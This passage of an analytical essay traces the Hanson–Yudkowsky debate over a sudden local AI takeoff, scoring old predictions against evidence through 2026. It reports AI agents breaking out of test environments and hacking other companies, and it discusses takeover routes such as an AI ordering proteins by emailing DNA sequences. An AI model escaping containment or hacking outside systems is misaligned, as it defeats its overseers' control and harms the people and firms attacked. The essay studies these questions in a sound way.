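Hanson argued that we see our own opinions up close and other people's from a distance. We explain our own by arguments and evidence, and theirs by stable traits such as their interests and background. In his example, a well-educated person argues for the value of education with someone who has little. The educated person can easily think that the other is belittling education because they lack it, but finds it hard to believe that their own reason for praising it is just that they have it.

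We all know in principle that we have interests too, and that other people have reasons. According to Hanson, the key error is that we wrongly believe we have already allowed for this. This would explain why two people who accept Aumann's theorem can each undercount the other's evidence, as in Yudkowsky's example of the discounted coin toss, without noticing.

Hanson wrote the post in the first person, but his example was invented and he didn't mention the AI debate, which had wound down a month earlier. A commenter, apparently Hal Finney, connected the post to the debate. If you have only a simplified picture of someone's mind, you will think that you understand them easily and that they can't understand you. The commenter thought he had seen signs of this in Hanson's discussion with Yudkowsky. Hanson agreed that thinking others are easy to understand makes us bolder in disagreeing with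 them, but said nothing about his own case.

Other commenters doubted that the bias fully explained the disagreement. Yudkowsky thought it explained why people go on disagreeing but not why they start, and added that disagreements last longer when the source of a belief is hard to communicate. Hanson accepted both points. A commenter called Vladimir argued that you have a good reason to prefer your own view even if the other person is equally likely to be right, because you can update your own model when new evidence arrives. He said that a conclusion taken from someone else without their model goes out of date as soon as you stop talking, and compared adopting one to correcting a weather model with another model's output for a single day. Hanson replied that understanding a position is valuable, but that this doesn't excuse you from taking the best position you know of now.

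Hanson's reply is right about what to believe today. But Vladimir's point explains why agreement may not last, and why reaching it properly can take a lot of work. To absorb Hanson's model and not just his number, Yudkowsky might have had to learn a good deal of growth economics.

Hanson revised the account in July 2010, in *Others' Views Are Detail*, after reading four new studies of attitudes to organ donation, euthanasia, illegal immigration and universal health care. A stranger's opinion influenced people when they thought about an issue concretely, but when they thought about it abstractly, they stuck to the values they had reported earlier. Hanson tentatively concluded that we treat other people's opinions as minor details, so we listen to them on small questions and ignore them on big ones. If so, we would expect people to listen least on subjects like the future of AI. But the studies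 measured political attitudes, which depend heavily on values, and Hanson was extending the results to questions of fact.

### Thinking about the far future

Hanson first used the near-far research to criticise forecasts. In *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, posted in the middle of the debate, he described experiments in which students were more confident that a study would confirm a theory if they expected the study to take place later. People also took bigger risks in bets about more distant times. He inferred that we are too confident about the far future and too ready to picture a global conflict with an alien, united enemy. He asked whether this sounded familiar, but granted that a bias towards a picture doesn't make it false.

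Yudkowsky objected that you can't make a forecast by reversing a bias. If people are biased towards a story with nine elements, it doesn't follow that all nine are false. Hanson had suggested that we were neglecting a future in which trillions of quirky creatures mostly live in peace, and Yudkowsky thought he had made the same mistake by reversing everything at once. Hanson answered that people seem to keep adding elements to such a story however many it already has.

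The research also raises a problem for Hanson's forecast. He listed relying too much on trends as one of the errors of far thinking, and his forecast extended the historical pattern of growth.

Hanson's remedy, in *Test Near, Apply Far*, was to apply to the distant future only ideas that had already worked on familiar cases. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to test the markets first on questions that would be settled soon. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before it existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to forecast it decently. This was a large concession, because Yudkowsky thought AI would be an event of the same kind.

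In *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, from June 2008, Hanson argued that anyone who prefers an inside view needs some reason to think that inside views do well in similar cases. That reason is itself an outside view, since it comes from comparing the case with others. For example, we trust engineers to calculate a rocket's path because such calculations have worked before. Neither Yudkowsky's inside view nor Hanson's outside view had such a record for events like superintelligence.

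In later posts Hanson continued to treat expectations like Yudkowsky's as products of far thinking. In 2010 he wrote that far thinking leads us to expect new technology from rare sparks of genius rather than from vast numbers of people working on tedious detail. He was now presenting one side of their old dispute about architecture and content as a bias. In 2012 he listed nineteen arguments that project a trend to its extreme and then recommend acting now, which he thought was usually a mistake. One of them was that AIs will eventually rule the world, so we should work out how to make a good one.

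These posts give reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's forecast, but they also fit the pattern Hanson had described in January 2009, in which we explain other people's views by their traits and our own by our reasons. He did apply the theory to himself once, in *Doubting My Far Mind* (2010), where he decided that he couldn't trust his abstract thinking about what he really wanted or how to get it. He applied this doubt to his choice of career and research topics, which included the economics of future robots, but not to his forecasts about those robots.

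### Why Yudkowsky felt free to disagree

Hanson explained Yudkowsky's attitude most fully in 2017, in *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of *Inadequate Equilibria*. He praised most of the book and agreed that individuals can often improve on official advice, because experts work in institutions that reward them for things other than giving good advice. For instance, drivers with a map can find better routes than the road signs suggest, since officials often choose signs to please residents who want less traffic.

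But this doesn't explain why anyone should expect to pick the right side when experts disagree. Hanson argued that to do so you have to be more meta-rational than the experts in the dispute, not just than the general public. He accepted that Yudkowsky's signs of good judgement, such as knowing Bayes' rule, might be real. But he wanted evidence that they work in practice, that some people apply them much more reliably than others, and that the effect is large enough to justify such large disagreements.

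Hanson then guessed that Yudkowsky was confident because he saw himself and his associates as only moderately smarter than other people, but as caring much more about the world and the truth. Hanson called this "a familiar story from a great many sides in a great many disputes". Most of those sides must be wrong, though some people no doubt do care more than others. Hanson had no method for identifying those people, and said that this was still the big open question about disagreement.

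Here Hanson was explaining why Yudkowsky wouldn't change his mind. Much of what Hanson wrote to him after 2008 instead restated his own argument about AI. One example is a 2013 reply about which past cases to compare AI with.

The review also contained an exception that suited Yudkowsky well. Hanson thought people trying hard to make a big advance might do best to assume they reason better than others, at least within their own subject. But an assumption can help someone do good research even if it is false, so this is a better reason for Yudkowsky to pursue his ideas than to be confident in them.

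### What Hanson kept and what he softened

Hanson continued to accept the norm. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018), he wrote that whether people are irrational when they knowingly disagree depends on the case for common priors. He defended his earlier argument about pre-priors with a new example. If you learned that someone had just put a probe in your brain and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to reverse the change.

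In 2019 Hanson compared disagreement to violence. Fights became much rarer, he said, once societies worked harder to find out who had started them and stopped admiring the fighters. He imagined a society that treated disagreement the same way, with neutral people investigating each case.

Hanson softened his advice in 2022, in *On Disagreement, Again*, after rereading Yudkowsky's book. He still thought that foreseeable disagreement showed that someone was being irrational, but he adopted what he called a "mixed intermediate position" on when you may conclude that the other person is the irrational one. In one of his examples, his wife wakes in the night and tells him that he is snoring, and he, half asleep, denies it. She can comfortably disagree because she has good evidence that his mind isn't working properly.

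Hanson generalised from such cases that if your expertise is similar to other people's, you may reject a consensus only if you can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic distorts most people's thinking. His main example was social desirability bias, which makes people unwilling to consider ideas that seem distasteful or low in status. He argued that a few weak clues are not enough, and that you can't assume such a distortion in everybody who disagrees with your many opinions. As a test, he proposed that you are probably too stubborn if you don't in fact defer to most people who seem smarter and better informed than you.

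### Hanson's own dissents

Hanson said that social desirability bias explained a great many of the disagreements he was willing to have. In November 2008, Econlib (2008) quoted his warning that the deep pleasure of sharing an unusual belief with friends is evil. He wrote that evidence may force you to disagree with a majority, but that you should take no pleasure in it.

Hanson sometimes deferred to others quite literally. The economist Bryan Caplan (2005), in *Contrarian like a conformist*, quoted Hanson's account of how he chose the subject of a book. Hanson sent ten options to friends, family and associates, turned the 56 replies into scores, and found that four ways of weighting them all put a book on disagreement slightly ahead. He announced that he would write it. This shows some willingness to be guided by other people, but it is much easier to let others choose a book topic than to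 let them decide what one believes about the world.

Medicine is a harder test, because Hanson has long argued that additional medical spending has close to zero health benefit. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* offers odds of nine to one that he is wrong, citing randomised trials and better survival from almost all diseases. Some of that evidence misses Hanson's claim, since medicine can do a great deal of good overall even if additional spending does little. The essay also argues that Hanson's studies don't support his claim. If so, the case illustrates a danger in Hanson's rule, because someone who thinks other people can't reason well about a topic may dismiss their evidence too easily.

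Yudkowsky could have used the same rule to justify his own position in 2008. When he complained that people dismissed his ideas for sounding like science fiction, he was close to accusing them of social desirability bias. In his 2022 post, Hanson also allows more freedom to people who know a topic almost as well as anyone alive but lack credentials, if insights into it don't quickly bring money or status. He says they should still respect base rates and test their views as hard and as fast as they can. Yudkowsky might reasonably have thought this described him. This allowance also offers an answer to the question at the end of *Wrapping Up*, since such a person could know something important and still be unable to convince the world.

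But neither exception gave Yudkowsky much reason to discount Hanson, who was used to defending ideas that other people found ugly and had spent months listening to the argument. Hanson needed evidence of the same kind to discount Yudkowsky, but the main defect he had identified was a weakness for abstract stories about the far future, which he thought everyone shared.

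## Did later rounds and later evidence bring them closer?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom again several times after 2008, while AI grew from a research subject into an industry. In June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

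The audience backed Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson counted this as a win but thought it probably reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such debates. The result is weak evidence because twenty fewer people voted the second time. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson lost seven, which could have happened if twenty people left early and nobody changed their mind.

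### The argument at Jane Street

In the transcript *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson told a questioner that he and Yudkowsky were arguing mainly about how local rapid change would be when it started, and much less about how fast it might eventually become. Software that steadily gets better at improving itself wouldn't give any one team much of an advantage. A foom would require one team to find an insight that quickly made it enormously better at self-improvement than every other team.

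Yudkowsky asked how Hanson knew that intelligence takes a thousand insights rather than a handful. As in 2008, Hanson relied mainly on what economists have learned about innovation. He also cited Eurisko, a program that both men respected. Its creator, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, gave it a simple design and the ability to modify itself, but its growth slowed and then stopped. Lenat decided that Eurisko had too little knowledge, and started Cyc to supply it.

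Yudkowsky treated Cyc as a test of this idea. If a lack of knowledge had stopped Eurisko, Cyc should have taken off, and after fifteen years it hadn't. Hanson answered that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough. Yudkowsky replied that this had been "incrementally more and more falsified", rather than calling it unfalsifiable. In a post after the debate, Hanson allowed that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format, without conceding anything about the importance of content.

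Hanson did accept that a sudden local jump was possible with brain emulation, his own favourite technology. An emulation needs a good brain scan, a working model of brain cells and enough computing power. If cheap computing comes last, the first emulations will be expensive and few. But if the scan or the cell model comes last, the team that completes it could suddenly run a great many emulations on computers that are already cheap. Hanson thought the second case relatively unlikely, but it suggests that he might have been persuaded about AI by evidence of a threshold below which an almost finished system is worth very little.

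Yudkowsky thought that minds had such a threshold. He argued that 90% of a human doesn't make 90% of a scientist, just as dialing 90% of a phone number correctly doesn't reach 90% of a person. Hanson doubted that brain design separated humans from chimpanzees, and suggested instead that our ancestors had evolved the social instincts to work together. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson replied that plenty of laboratory jobs don't need much intelligence, which made the audience laugh but didn't answer whether a chimpanzee could discover anything.

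They also differed over secrecy. Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson compared this with Silicon Valley, where companies accept that their secrets will leak because they benefit from other companies' leaks. Yudkowsky thought such leaking was more like a weak form of publication than a trade, and said he had never seen companies swap innovations while hiding them from everybody else.

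An audience member objected that even a brilliant AI would have to wait for mines and factories. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One alien says they will never amount to much, because their brains have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, so they can't grow new limbs or spit venom. Humans got around this by building factories, far faster than evolution had built ribosomes. An AI might likewise start by emailing DNA sequences to a company that returned the corresponding proteins within 72 hours. This answers the claim that an AI must use human infrastructure, but it doesn't show that the new infrastructure would be quick to design.

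### Reference classes and returns

Yudkowsky later complained that arguments like this one turn into "reference class tennis", in which each person picks the set of past cases that supports their forecast and rejects everyone else's. He wrote that Hanson saw farming and industry as the one true comparison, and that he had never been able to persuade Hanson otherwise. He found it easier to talk to Bostrom, because they would describe a particular AI design and try to work out what it would do.

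Hanson quoted the complaint in *Foom Debate, Again* in February 2013 and denied that it described his position. He compared foom with earlier jumps in growth because, if it happened, it would be a sudden and lasting jump in the growth of the world's overall capacity. That is a good reason to look at the earlier jumps, but it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's underlying question of how much weight they deserve against a theory about minds.

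Yudkowsky tried to put the question in economic terms that year in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what returns an AI would get from using each gain in ability to improve itself further. He also contrasted the outside view with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in past data can break down when the conditions behind them change.

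This brought Yudkowsky's language closer to Hanson's, but not his conclusions. He ranked better minds first, then bigger or faster minds, then more minds. He expected better algorithms to matter more than extra hardware. But he conceded that he couldn't rule out a large agency developing AI on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, which is roughly how companies later built it.

In July 2014, six years after the original debate, Hanson still objected mainly to locality. His post *I Still Don't Get Foom* was mainly a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but not that one project using a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from losing to a single human with ordinary tools to taking over the world. He treated intelligence as ability averaged over many tasks, and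 thought that both brains and computers did those tasks by combining many specialised parts. On that view, an AI could not become better at everything by improving any single thing.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong review, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction at length. He argued that humans had spent centuries building up knowledge of Go, and that the program had discarded it all and played better as a result. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be saying that such stores of knowledge would prevent rapid gains, so he thought the result fit his own theory far better than Hanson's.

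Yudkowsky expected the reply that Go is a closed world, where a program can practise endlessly against itself. He pointed out that humans had still needed centuries to learn it. He thought Hanson might now say that some facts about the real world are very hard to discover, however fast an AI thinks, and that an AI couldn't quickly absorb them from people either. If so, Yudkowsky wanted to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because everyone's survival would depend on its being true.

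Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but not much. He argued that computer science had already produced many simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, without producing a general intelligence. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and he thought combining them was the hard part.

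Both men therefore agreed which way the evidence pointed but disagreed about how strong it was. Hanson was right that his theory had always allowed fast progress by narrow tools. But probably few narrow results would have tested the theory better, since Go experts had accumulated exactly the sort of content that Hanson valued. Eight years later, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote, still used the program to argue that AI doesn't stop at the human level. He and his co-writers expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people.

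In September 2019, Hanson still thought it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people would know more about the problem later, and that money already spent wouldn't be available then.

### After language models

By the time Yudkowsky talked to Ngo in 2021, companies had built large language models, which learn to predict text and can then do many tasks they weren't individually trained for. Yudkowsky now thought he had been wrong in the debate by being too close to Hanson, and that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". He said Hanson had expected an AI to need separate training in many areas, which implied that something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should not exist. Yudkowsky had expected a complex design to generalise across areas, and a simpler one had generalised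 even further.

The 2023 review checked this against the book of the debate. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that humans can design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars, but the reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. Yudkowsky also seems to have remembered his prediction as more precise than it was. He had clearly predicted that an AI capable of human-level research would be able to learn many different jobs, but he had not clearly predicted that its architecture would be simple.

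Yudkowsky also became more careful about when a foom would start. He has written that an AI might begin to take off while it was in some sense dumber than a human, perhaps because its parts were easier to test separately. But he strongly predicted a foom only for an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, the mathematician often cited as one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century. One reason he gave for this caution was that he had been wrong about deep learning, which had scaled and generalised much earlier than his argument against Hanson implied.

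Hanson restated his position in 2023, soon after chatbots became popular. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. After that, he predicted, it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years today.

All three of Hanson's figures are later or slower than those he gave in 2008, when he thought a jump was likely within a century and expected the transition to take a few years at most. He may only have rounded the figures more cautiously, but they had not moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

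In a passage that *While I've written on this many times before* quotes, Hanson argued that a ten-year transition would give people plenty of time to notice problems with an AI's goals through the ordinary testing that developers of big computer systems already do. He added that in past transitions large parts of the world had grown together, without one tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest. He also thought it was an odd time to worry, because chatbots were especially unlike the AI that people feared, which would improve itself, act on its own across many areas and hide its intentions.

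That last point soon became dated. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents at OpenAI began breaking out of their test environments in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed some of this at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the company had first implied. People found the problem before it became a catastrophe, as Hanson had expected, but they found some of it months late. The agents were also much more like the systems he had contrasted with chatbots.

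### Two estimates of doom

In July 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and largely shares Yudkowsky's worries. Hanson put the chance of doom from AI below 1% and Shapira put it at about 50%. Yudkowsky's own figure is far higher. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times profile, the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the reporter's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%.

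Odds of doom of 199 to 1 and 1 to 99 differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, compared with a factor of at least 11 for foom in 2008. But foom and doom are different events, since a world could survive a foom or be destroyed by AI without one. The two factors therefore don't show how much the disagreement has grown.

How far apart they are also depends a lot on what Hanson counts as doom. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania considers Hanson far more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but says Hanson's expected future is one in which machines, our "deformed and misshapen descendants", resemble us for a while until we lose control. Yudkowsky would probably call many such futures doom, whereas Hanson might count the machines as our heirs.

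One LessWrong commenter recalled Hanson putting the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. If that is right, the factor separating his odds from Yudkowsky's falls from about 20,000 to less than 500. That is still enormous, but most of the original factor would come from a difference in what a word was taken to mean.

Their most recent direct exchange concerned values more than foom. In September 2025 Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). As he summarised the book's argument, training an AI tells you little about what it will want once it is powerful, just as nobody could easily have predicted from evolution that humans would like ice cream or contraception. Killing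 us would help the AI get most of the things it might want.

Hanson objected that this argument would also give us reason to fear our human descendants, who will differ from us because of selection and training too. Some people had answered that AI might change faster. He replied that human culture can also change values quickly, and that he didn't see why clock time should matter compared with how much the creatures involved experience.

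Hanson particularly doubted three of the book's claims: that joy and happiness are rare among possible minds, that past training doesn't let you predict anything, and that people must exert all their influence on AI early. He thought there might instead be a long period in which people could watch how AIs behave and reward what they liked.

The second of these doubts started a useful argument when someone reposted Hanson's piece on another forum in January 2026. Falk Lieder, a commenter, argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals crude detectors for useful things such as calories, and something new can set those detectors off. Erich Grunewald replied that this explanation works less well for poetry, monasticism or a peacock's tail, which seems right. We might be able to predict that training will go wrong, but not how.

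Hanson's third doubt depends on how suddenly AI gains power, so the old dispute still matters to the new one. Yudkowsky's side has partly moved away from that old dispute. The book's central claim, which The Decoder quotes, is that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. That could be true even if no project got far ahead of the others.

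Critics have questioned whether the argument works without a sudden jump. One pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario gains the ability and the desire to escape more or less overnight. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complained that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has become less worried since. Gioino (2026) reported in October, in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, that Soares thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left. Yudkowsky himself has usually been reluctant to give dates.

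### Scoring the old predictions

The 2023 review is the most careful attempt to decide who predicted better. To avoid picking favourable quotations, its author considered only predictions from the book of the debate, which covers 2008 to 2013, and only those on which strong evidence had since come in. The author phrased each prediction so that Yudkowsky would say yes and Hanson no, then asked whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

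| Prediction | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will come before emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little if the architecture is right | Unclear |
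| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Unclear whether Yudkowsky predicted it |

The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader who cared a great deal about Cyc might call it a draw. The author gave Yudkowsky only a little credit on emulations because both men had been very unsure about timing. The author was also impressed by Hanson's use of ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would become more alike and that advances would spread between projects, whereas Yudkowsky had based his expectations about computing power largely on human evolution.

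The score of three to two is less informative than it looks, because two of Hanson's three points have much the same cause. Nearly all leading AI projects adopted neural networks, and then the transformer, a type of neural network, which made it easier to share both learned content and better methods. If we count those two points as one, the clear results are tied at two each.

Readers disputed even that success. The author had pointed out that engineers can adapt a language model to handle images, and can sometimes combine two image models by averaging their internal numbers. One commenter replied that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse hardly anything, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Others gave examples of averaging language models, but accepted that it generally works only if the models share a starting point and early training. Hobbyists also used a cruder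 method, training small models on text that GPT-4 had written. That counts as trading knowledge if Yudkowsky meant any transfer at all, but not if he meant a direct transfer of thoughts.

The prediction about human knowledge was even harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero was evidence for Yudkowsky, but language models, which learn from a large part of everything people have written, were evidence for Hanson. The author added that the best programs for the video games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* had needed human data to get started. This is true of *StarCraft II*, but OpenAI trained its *Dota 2* program by having it play against itself, so that game supports Yudkowsky. Another reader thought that Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed he expected engineers to build up skills one by one, and that he should lose points because a single general method had succeeded.

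The later evidence seemed strongest on computing power. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power that researchers used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the day could run a mind about as clever as a human's, and that perhaps one from 1996 could.

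One reader suggested that if modern chips had been sent back to 2008, researchers might have discovered modern methods sooner. With the papers describing those methods, though, researchers might have got further still, and would have bought more hardware once they knew what to do with it. Another reader pointed out that a laptop can run a language model, even though training one takes far more computing. The author replied that these small models were much less capable and couldn't go on learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a complete mind.

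A later reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still can't agree whether it came true after the evidence is in. This criticism of both men is harsh, since neither wrote his posts as a list of bets, but it applies to several rows in the table.

### Locality in 2026

Three more years of evidence have made some of these questions easier to judge. On locality, the leading companies are close together. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by models from OpenAI and Google.

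Companies that let anyone download their models aren't far behind either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

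This is what Hanson predicted, and it is hard to reconcile with a small team in a basement whose discoveries don't spread. Released models don't show the whole gap, because companies use stronger ones internally first. But no company has yet stayed far ahead of the rest of the world.

How much a three-month lead matters depends on how capability grows. Suppose two companies follow the same path thirteen weeks apart. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability instead follows Yudkowsky's toy model of engineers running on their own chips, speed at time t is 1/(C − t) and becomes infinite at time C. When the leader is w weeks from C, it is ahead by a factor of 1 + 13/w, which is 2 at thirteen weeks and 14 at one week.

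The same lead is harmless in the first case and decisive in the second. Hanson therefore has the better record on the years before any foom, but the evidence can't yet rule out a foom that starts from a narrow lead. None of this gave Hanson a reason to change his mind. Yudkowsky now claims that any group could kill everyone, so his main warning depends less on who is in front.

### Algorithms and computing power in 2026

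The 2023 verdict on computing power now looks too generous to Hanson. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Ho and colleagues had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about sixfold a year.

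That supports Yudkowsky's belief that algorithms matter most, but not his belief that they would make large computers unnecessary. A desktop from 2008, generously assumed to perform a hundred billion operations a second, would need about 32 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for another decade, they would become about 60 million times more efficient, and the same desktop could do the equivalent training in roughly six months. He might therefore turn out to be right about what is possible, but long after his forecast of how people would get there had failed.

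Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. And a large total gain from algorithms may come from many small ones. Hanson had always expected thousands of small insights, so the finding supports Yudkowsky's view of how much algorithms matter but doesn't show that he was right to expect a few deep insights.

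By 2021, Yudkowsky had conceded that more computing power took existing methods further than he had expected, although he blamed researchers' limitations for how much computing power those methods needed. Kaplan's article appeared on 4 December 2026, too late to influence Hanson's reply to the book or Yudkowsky's post on the book's first anniversary.

### Recursion in 2026

For most of the debate's history, nobody could measure how far AI was improving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These estimates are rough because they rely on ratings by the company's own models, but the change is too large to dismiss.

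Häggström's calculation about word processors gives an idea of how much a 26% share could speed up research. If the work that Claude led took no time at all, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The present share is thus compatible with Hanson's steady growth, though Engelbart's tools never took over anything like a quarter of the work of improving themselves. Claude's share also rose at a rate closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

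Yudkowsky was right that such a loop would form inside an AI company. But so far the loop includes the company's staff, its chip suppliers and ideas from rival laboratories, which makes it closer to the economy-wide process that Hanson described. We would have better evidence of foom if one company's research sped up much more than its rivals' and the company stayed ahead as a result.

Some other forecasters have moved a long way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes people revising their forecasts in November after a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. One was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued against Yudkowsky for years that progress would be fast but continuous. Christiano now thought that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

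Economists as a group have been harder to persuade. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart of growth forecasts by the economist Tom Cunningham, who separates "AI insiders" from "economists and institutionalists". The two groups had disagreed for several years and still disagreed widely even when they had an incentive to find common ground. The magazine suggests that they may disagree because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

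## Which condition of the theorem failed, and does that count against the norm?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both knew that their probabilities differed, so at least one condition of Aumann's theorem must have failed. There are five main explanations, and more than one may be true.

### Different priors

Hanson and Yudkowsky started from different views of the world. Hanson began with the record of economic growth and Yudkowsky with the origins of life and human intelligence, and neither adopted the other's list of relevant cases.

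Their reactions to AlphaGo Zero also point to different priors. Both men agreed that the result favoured Yudkowsky, but they disagreed about how much. In Aumann's theorem, a prior assigns a probability to every combination of how the world might work and what people might observe, so it fixes the likelihood ratio of every observation. Two people with a common prior and the same information can't give a public event different weights.

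Two people with different priors can update differently on the same evidence, even if they start out equally confident in a theory. Suppose both give the theory a 10% chance, which is odds of 1:9. One thinks a new result is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and the other thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely. The first moves to 25% and the second to about 12%, and neither has made a mistake in updating.

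But a prior in Aumann's sense is what someone would believe before seeing any evidence. By 2008 Hanson had spent years studying economics, and Yudkowsky had spent years thinking about minds. Their apparently different priors may be the result of different reading and experience, and under the theorem, differences in information can't sustain a known disagreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical priors as problematic in practical cases. That is a fair general doubt, but it doesn't show whether priors were the problem here.

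Hanson and Yudkowsky each argued that the other had made a mistake, and neither used different priors to excuse the disagreement. Hanson could hardly have used that excuse, because by his own argument about pre-priors he would have had to show that his prior came from a better source than Yudkowsky's.

### Doubt about the other's reasoning

Two people can reach agreement by stating their opinions only if it is common knowledge that both are honest and reason well. The evidence on this condition is much more direct. Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't be sure how far Hanson trusted him, and he suspected that Hanson hadn't read his posts properly. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario flattered people who wanted to be Einstein. They doubted each other's reasoning much more than each other's honesty.

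The question is whether Hanson and Yudkowsky doubted each other enough to explain their disagreement. Cowen and Hanson argue that small doubts allow only small disagreements, because a person's estimate is a weighted average of what they would say if the doubt were justified and what they would say if it weren't.

Suppose Hanson and Yudkowsky would have agreed if they had trusted each other completely, and would have been 20 percentage points apart if they had ignored each other. To end up nine points apart, the distance between 1% and 10%, each would have to think there was a 45% chance that the other's opinion was worthless. If they would have been 60 points apart when they ignored each other, a 15% chance would be enough.

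Modest distrust could therefore explain the gap if Yudkowsky's probability was near the 10% that Hanson used as a lower limit. If it was 60%, each man would have had to think the other's opinion was probably worthless, even on the most generous assumptions, which is a harsh view of a colleague he had chosen to debate for months.

This explanation has the best support of the five because both men wrote down their doubts about each other's reasoning. It leaves open the hardest question, which is whether they had good grounds for those doubts.

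### Unstated numbers and different questions

The theorem also assumes that both probabilities are common knowledge. In 2008 Hanson gave an upper limit for his own probability and a guess at a lower limit for Yudkowsky's, but they never took turns announcing their estimates, as Bayesians in the theory do. Finney had made a similar observation in June, before the main debate, in the comments on *The Rhythm of Disagreement*. He wrote that they seemed to dance around their differences and that he seldom saw the issue "fully joined". He admitted that he also tended to veer off when he was about to disagree openly with someone he respected.

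In December Finney asked Yudkowsky what would happen if he and Hanson could only tell each other their estimates, without giving arguments. Finney suggested imagining this with a question neither cared much about, such as which of two films would earn more.

Cowen and Hanson point out, however, that the exact figures don't have to be common knowledge, so the missing numbers matter less. It is enough for both people to be mutually aware that one estimate is at least as high as the other.

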